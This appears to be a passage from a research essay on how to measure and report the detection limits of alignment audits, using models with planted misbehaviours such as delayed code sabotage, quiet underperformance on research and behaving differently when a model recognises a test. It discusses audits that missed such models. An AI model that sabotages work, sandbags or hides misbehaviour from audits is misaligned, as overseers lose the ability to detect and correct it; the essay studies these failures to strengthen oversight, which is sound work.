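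The search missed the fourth incident because it had left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, so a more sensitive classifier wouldn't have helped. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Recovering four known cases is a useful check, but it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%.

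### Reporting the worst limit

Since nobody knows which planted models best resemble natural ones, a cautious tester would plant the same behaviour in several ways and report the highest detection limit. Suppose a tool's LoD95 is 7% for models trained on documents, 12% for models trained on demonstrations and 35% for models distilled from another model organism. The tester should report 35% as the headline figure and list the other two beside it. If the tool doesn't find 95% of the plants made by one of these methods at any strength tested, the headline should be that it has no LoD95 in the range tested.

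The conclusion to draw from a negative audit depends on which test models natural behaviour resembles. Suppose the prior probability that a model has the behaviour is 10% and the audit's false positive rate is 5%. Using AuditBench's success rates, a negative audit would lower that probability to 5.4% if natural behaviour resembles the easiest group of models (51.3% average success), but only to 8.3% if it resembles the hardest (22.2%). Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training can create false confidence.

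Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled models, which take few resources to make and were among the hardest to interpret in their tests. The tester should cover the same range of expression rates with each planting method. Otherwise, one method's signals may seem inherently harder to detect when they are only weaker.

The worst detection limit measured across several planting methods is not an upper bound on the limit for natural behaviour. If natural behaviour were another random draw from the same pool as three planting methods, it would be harder to detect than all three a quarter of the time. With seven methods, the chance would be one in eight. Natural behaviour may come from a different pool, so the real chance could be higher.

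### What laboratories and institutes report

Anthropic has tested its audits on models with planted behaviours since at least 2025, when its pilot risk report included a section on "Model Organism Trials" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview describes four such tests. The latest used a model that introduces bugs into code only after several sessions with the same external memory file. The researchers hadn't trained the model to hide this behaviour, but they had chosen one that would be hard to find. Anthropic reports that its "alignment audit did not detect this model."

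Anthropic thinks the miss fits its view that audits may overlook behaviours that rarely or never occur under audit conditions. Its monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors detected the data used to plant it. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi takes the miss as confirmation that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every evaluation, but still trusts Anthropic's assessment of this model.

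The April update says audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises, but a footnote reports that in one of them, an automated agent examined ten models that had been instructed to show odd behaviours and identified seven. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. One of the three models it missed quietly underperformed on research, a behaviour that could pass for ordinary weakness and is directly relevant to the risks in the update.

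In another exercise, Anthropic trained four models to be subtly misaligned, using realistic versions of its normal training process, so they are closer to natural cases than most planted models are. The audit rated all four as less aligned than their baseline models, and a brief human review found serious deception in each. But the review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baselines. The update doesn't state the threshold needed to decide whether those count as false alarms.

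The update reports these results as successes, failures or counts, without expression rates, detection limits or intervals. Treutlein and colleagues did measure strength in the saboteur experiment, but they tested each saboteur at only one strength. On coding sessions from outside users, the two subtler saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of responses, and the audit still found examples. Detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 84%.

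The missed model would be a good starting point for a graded series. Researchers could train versions that begin to sabotage code after one, two, four or eight sessions with the same memory file, and find the number of sessions at which the audit no longer detects the sabotage. Raising the expression rate alone would do little to make the sabotage easier to detect if the audit never reuses a memory file.

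Anthropic tries to stop models from recognising tests by suppressing the activations associated with that recognition, a technique it calls realism steering. It says it has no direct evidence that this would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also acknowledges that it hasn't quantified how well it screens training tasks for flaws that reward bad behaviour. Planted examples of graded strength could provide the missing measurements in both cases.

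The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the sandbagging game in which Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate detection rates from so few models. The institute also tests commercial models for unwanted behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. This affects how to read a negative result, because a detection rate measured on models that behave the same in tests and in real use may not apply to a model that behaves differently.

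Formal safety arguments also use negative audits as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the alignment assessment as a reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, using only the company's internal version of the report. Outside reviewers in that position can't rerun the audits, so they can check how much evidence a negative result provides only if the developer gives them the detection rates, the strengths of the planted signals and the false positive rate.
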